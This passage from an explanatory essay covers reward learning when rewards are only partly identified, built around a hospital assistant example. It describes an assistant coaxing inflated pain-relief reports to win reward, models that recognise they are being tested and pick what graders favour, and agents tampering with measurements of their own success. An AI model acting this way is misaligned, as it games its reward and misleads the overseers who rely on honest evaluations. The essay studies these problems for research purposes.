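Better ratings would reduce that factor. If the hospital scored the assistant after a nurse had examined the patient, or a week later, after the patient had described her stay, fewer mistaken scores would favour a reward-seeker. If there were two such scores in every 100 instead of 20, the factor would fall from 6.7 to 1.2. Even perfect scores would not separate the two aims, though, because a reward-seeker would still pursue the later, better score.

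To separate them, the hospital has to vary what the assistant believes about the grader while keeping the patients' interests the same. Højmark and colleagues do this, applying designed variation to the rating process. The method works as a measurement because nobody scores the model's behaviour for training. If the hospital started to reward the assistant for ignoring its grader, the assistant could learn that ignoring the grader earns a high score.

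Models can also choose differently because they recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences openly in the prompt, some models reasoned that they were being tested and chose the users' preference because they expected graders to reward it. Teaching models the beliefs through documents beforehand is meant to keep them from recognising the test, but this may become harder as models learn more about how developers test them.

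Evidence from inside a model does not depend on the choice of examples in the same way. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Two models that behave identically in every scored example could still differ in this test. However, a model may need to represent its grader for legitimate reasons, such as working out what an unclear task requires.

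## Choosing actions while the weights remain undetermined

Patients need treatment even if nobody has settled how much relief and reports each matter. The hospital can act on one pair of weights that fits the data, as it would with a standard reward model. Or it can keep every pair that fits and look for actions that do reasonably well under all of them.

The econometrician Charles Manski has developed the second approach, called partial identification, since about 1990. Analysts work out what the data imply without further assumptions and report every value consistent with the data, called the identified set. They narrow this set only with assumptions they can defend. Suppose a hospital asks 100 patients whether a drug helped, and 80 answer, 60 of them with a yes. Without information about the other 20, the hospital can conclude only that the drug helped between 60 and 80 of the 100. It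 could get a single figure, 75, by assuming that the patients who didn't answer resemble those who did, but the survey cannot support that assumption. A larger survey with the same response rate would still leave a range 20 percentage points wide.

A range is enough for some decisions. If an older drug helped 55 patients in 100, the new one is better at every value in the range. If the older drug helped 70, either could be better, and the hospital needs a rule for choosing without knowing which. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) names Manski among the economists who advocated decision theory for choices between treatments, and still uses minimax regret, one of the rules below.

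### Two kinds of caution

Take the assistant's earlier choice between outcome A, with one point each of relief and reported relief, and outcome B, in which it coaxes a report of three points from a patient with only 0.2 points of relief. Suppose the hospital has ruled out negative weights. Let $t$ be the weight on relief and $1-t$ the weight on report, with $t$ anywhere from 0 to 1. Then

$$V(A) = t + (1-t) = 1, \qquad V(B) = 0.2t + 3(1-t) = 3 - 2.8t$$

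and B is better if $t$ is below 5/7.

One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's value and the value of the best option available. Choosing A forgoes two points if only reports count, while choosing B forgoes 0.8 if only relief counts. A hospital willing to treat all values of $t$ as equally likely could compare the options' average values.

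| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | 1 | 0.2 | A |
| Lowest maximum regret | 2 | 0.8 | B |
| Highest average value | 1 | 1.6 | B |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret are both cautious, but the worst-case rule guards against bad outcomes and minimax regret guards against missed opportunities. A developer therefore can't program a system to "be cautious when the weights are uncertain" without specifying which kind of caution.

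The gap between the rules widens as the assistant gets better at coaxing out high reports. If B produced a report of 30 points, its worst case would still be 0.2 and its maximum regret 0.8, but A's maximum regret would rise to 29 and B's average value to 15.1. The worst-case rule removes the assistant's incentive to search for exaggerated reports, while minimax regret and averaging leave it in place.

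Another awkward property of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose the assistant could also give a sedative, D, which eases the pain by 2.5 points but leaves the patient able to report only 0.5. The maximum regret is now 2 for A, 2.3 for B and 2.5 for D, so the hospital should switch from B to A.

### What an answer is worth

The hospital could try to learn $t$ before choosing. If all values are equally likely and it goes by the average, it will choose B without asking. An answer changes that choice only if $t$ is above 5/7, which has a probability of 2/7. In those cases switching to A gains between 0 and 0.8 points, or 0.4 on average, so learning $t$ is worth

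$$\tfrac{2}{7}\times 0.4 \approx 0.11$$

points. This is a small sum for one patient, but if the same answer guides the treatment of 1,000 similar patients, it is worth about 114 points. The hospital doesn't even need the exact value of $t$, because knowing whether A or B is better is enough for this decision.

Actual raters give less reliable answers. If they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and one of them prefers A, B's expected advantage falls from 0.6 to about 0.23. The hospital should still choose B, so asking a single rater has no value here. If two raters both prefer A, A becomes the slightly better choice.

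A hospital that follows the worst-case rule gains more from asking. Without an answer, it chooses A, which is worth 1. If it knew $t$, it would get about 1.71 on average, so the answer is worth about 0.71.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Developers sometimes write a reward by hand instead of learning it from comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind.

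Suppose the hospital writes a reward of one point for each point of reported relief, having considered only patients who report exactly what they feel. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the average relief and reported relief that an assistant would produce among those patients by maximising the stated reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the setting they considered:

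$$P(\text{stated reward}\mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,(w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2)\big)$$

Here $w$ contains the true weights, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Since $\phi_1 = \phi_2$ for these patients, the probability depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so the stated reward is equally likely whether only relief matters or only the report does, even though the designer wrote "report".

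The robot then draws many sets of weights from the resulting distribution and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It can take the worst case over a whole plan or separately at each step, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose a plan gives a patient one afternoon with three points of silent relief and another with three points of unfounded report. The whole plan is worth three points for every value of $t$. But each afternoon is worth nothing under some value of $t$, so the step-by-step calculation gives a total of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version, which is more conservative, to be more robust, probably because they could draw only a limited number of weights, and a single draw rarely captures every danger at once.

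"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map also has lava, which she forgot to mention, on 5 per cent of its squares.

In one version, two sensors' readings are perfectly collinear in training, but the sensors later disagree about lava, which looks like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the target, while the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree. In a harder version, the robot receives 50 measurements of each square and has no indicator for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the cautious robot still avoided lava more often than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer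 based her reward on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Their appendix describes a problem that also affects the choice between A and B, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero. If A is the zero point, B changes relief by −0.8 and reported relief by +2. Its worst case is −0.8, so the hospital should keep A. If B is the zero point, A changes relief by +0.8 and reported relief by −2. Its worst case is −2, so the hospital should keep B. Comparisons between records cannot determine the zero point because they identify only differences between rewards. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares the options with each other.

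Of the three baselines Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of the two maps. Another possible reason appears in the ward example. If relief equals reported relief in the baseline, subtracting the baseline lowers every outcome's value by the same amount whatever $t$ is, so the choice is still A.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extends the idea by letting a designer write a separate reward for each environment. The method treats these rewards as evidence about one true reward, and the paper studies how people used it in a grid world and in planning a robot's movements. A hospital could write one reward for an ordinary ward and another for intensive care. Because patients on ventilators report nothing, the intensive care reward would be evidence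 only about the weight on relief.

### Bounding the error

Developers usually respond to an undetermined reward by collecting more feedback or adding assumptions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead calculate how much harm the ambiguity could do in a given use of the reward. They consider all the rewards that fit the feedback, choose the output with the smallest worst-case error across those rewards, and report that error with the output.

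The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of acting to another. It finds the lowest and highest strengths of preference that fit the feedback and returns the midpoint, so its error is at most half the difference between them.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and these objects lie along a three-lane road. The Rob-ReL algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but after six demonstrations and comparisons it could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. A developer who picked an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by about 1.64, if that reward gave a value at one end of the range and the truth lay at the other.

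Halving the worst-case error is useful, but the range includes zero, so Alice's feedback doesn't establish which way she would rather steer. The bound makes this clear, whereas a single fitted reward would hide it. The example is also very small, and Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm exact information about how the car moves. They prove that it can also work with estimates, using a number of samples that stays manageable as the problem grows, but the proof covers only this kind of question.

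For A and B, the same calculation puts B's advantage between −0.8 and 2. The midpoint is 0.6, which can be wrong by at most 1.4. A hospital that acted on the midpoint would choose B, as it would under minimax regret. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, so a developer who wants to prevent coaxing cannot rely on this form of robustness.

### Generating the rival interpretations

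The calculations so far require a list of the rival rewards. Such a list is easy to write for two named features, but a neural network that reads text or images does not come with one. Several methods therefore train networks to produce rival interpretations of the same examples, and a person then chooses between them.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a medical case in which many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not been treated yet.

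The DivDis method trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Training makes both heads fit the labelled examples and makes their predictions on a second, unlabelled set as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that always reversed the other would rely on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that does better on them.

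Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which, during training, every waterbird appeared against water and every land bird against land. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of networks trained in the ordinary way on their worst combination. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128.

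Stuart Armstrong calls the general task "concept extrapolation". In 2022 his company, Aligned AI, released HappyFaces, a benchmark of face images with a word written across each one. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations, and an algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words. An algorithm that behaves mostly at random can score 0.75. The company's method scored 0.925 when face and word conflicted in 10 per cent of the unlabelled images, and averaged 0.903 as that share ranged from 0 to 30 per cent.

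In 2023 the company applied its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. ACE explored levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals. It could then pursue both, or show a person one image for each goal and ask which deserved a high reward. The standard agent succeeded slightly more often than an agent that only ran and jumped to the right. ACE doubled that margin when it pursued both goals, and more than quadrupled it when it asked the person.

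Later research supports the general approach more than it supports these particular figures. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compared ACE with other methods on six datasets with perfectly correlated features, though not on HappyFaces or CoinRun. They found that each method's performance depends on how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data. DivDis works best when they conflict in about 50 per cent of examples, while the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, works best at 100 per cent.

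Suppose half of the ward's unlabelled records show relief, half show a report of relief, and the two conflict in 10 per cent. Heads that tracked relief and report perfectly would disagree in 10 per cent of records, but independent heads would disagree in 50 per cent. DivDis favours independent heads, so it penalises the correct pair of interpretations. ACE instead finds the records on which its heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those records. The developer only has to set a minimum share of conflicting records. When Daniels and colleagues set this minimum at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods on data with 10 per cent conflicts. When they set it at 50 per cent, ACE did best on data with at least that share of conflicts, but poorly on data with a smaller share.

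They also tested ACE on a problem much like coaxing, in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements of its own success. The model learns from cases with trustworthy measurements and must then separate real successes from faked ones, which made up about a tenth of the new cases. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method. On the other, it beat the standard baselines but not a method that looks for traces of failed tampering. ACE doesn't use such traces, so it might still help against an agent that leaves none.

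Unlike designed comparisons, all of these methods rely on existing data, so they need unlabelled examples in which the features do not occur together. A hospital could use video of patients who hide their pain, even if nobody had judged how good their afternoons were. If the hospital's only record of relief is what patients say, the data contains no examples on which the heads could usefully disagree.

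### Inaction, questions and missing rivals

With non-negative weights that add up to one, an outcome's worst-case value is the smaller of its two features. Maximizing this value protects a patient from coaxing, but it fails a patient on a ventilator. A dose that eases her pain by three points produces no report, so its worst-case value is zero, the same as doing nothing. If the dose has any downside, the assistant will leave her in pain. Minimax regret recommends the dose, because withholding it could forgo three points, but it also recommends coaxing in the choice between A and B.

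An agent becomes more likely to do nothing as the number of features with undetermined weights grows. Suppose an action certainly adds one point of value but also affects ten features, each of which might add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case, these ten effects cancel the whole benefit, although if they were independent they would typically total only about 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer more questions.

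An agent can also avoid inaction by pursuing every candidate goal at once. This worked fairly well in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end of the level. Similarly, a nurse can ease a patient's pain and ask how she feels. But an assistant with time for only one of A and B cannot satisfy both interpretations.

Questions take up people's time, and some rival interpretations differ on almost every unfamiliar case, so it seems better to ask when the expected benefit outweighs the time spent than whenever two interpretations differ. Asking about an interpretation takes less time than asking about each case, since one answer can settle many later decisions, but ten independent ambiguities still require at least ten reliable answers. Producing the rival interpretations also takes computation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*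 (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) describes an existing approach, which trains models to make different predictions on supplied examples, as computationally demanding.

A person can choose only among the rival models they are given. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) independently tested DivDis and the method from *Agree to Disagree*. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had the wrong share of examples in which the features conflict, and by up to 20 points when the second-best network replaced the best one.

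Adding rivals did not help DivDis. With the second-best network, its score on the group of birds it classified worst was about 49 per cent with two heads and 48 per cent with five. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled examples with two possible labels, $2n-1$ rivals can all differ from each other on at least half of the examples even if none does better than guessing. Whether the right interpretation is among the rivals depends largely on what the network tends to learn anyway, so these methods still rely on a prior.

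A missing rival also undermines the rules for choosing cautiously. Suppose the better dose from the earlier example also leaves the patient too drowsy to recognise her family, and no patient in the training records was drowsy. The dose beats A for every value of $t$, so all three rules favour it over A, and a question about relief and report would seem pointless. If none of the rivals includes drowsiness, the assistant will give her the dose without asking anyone.
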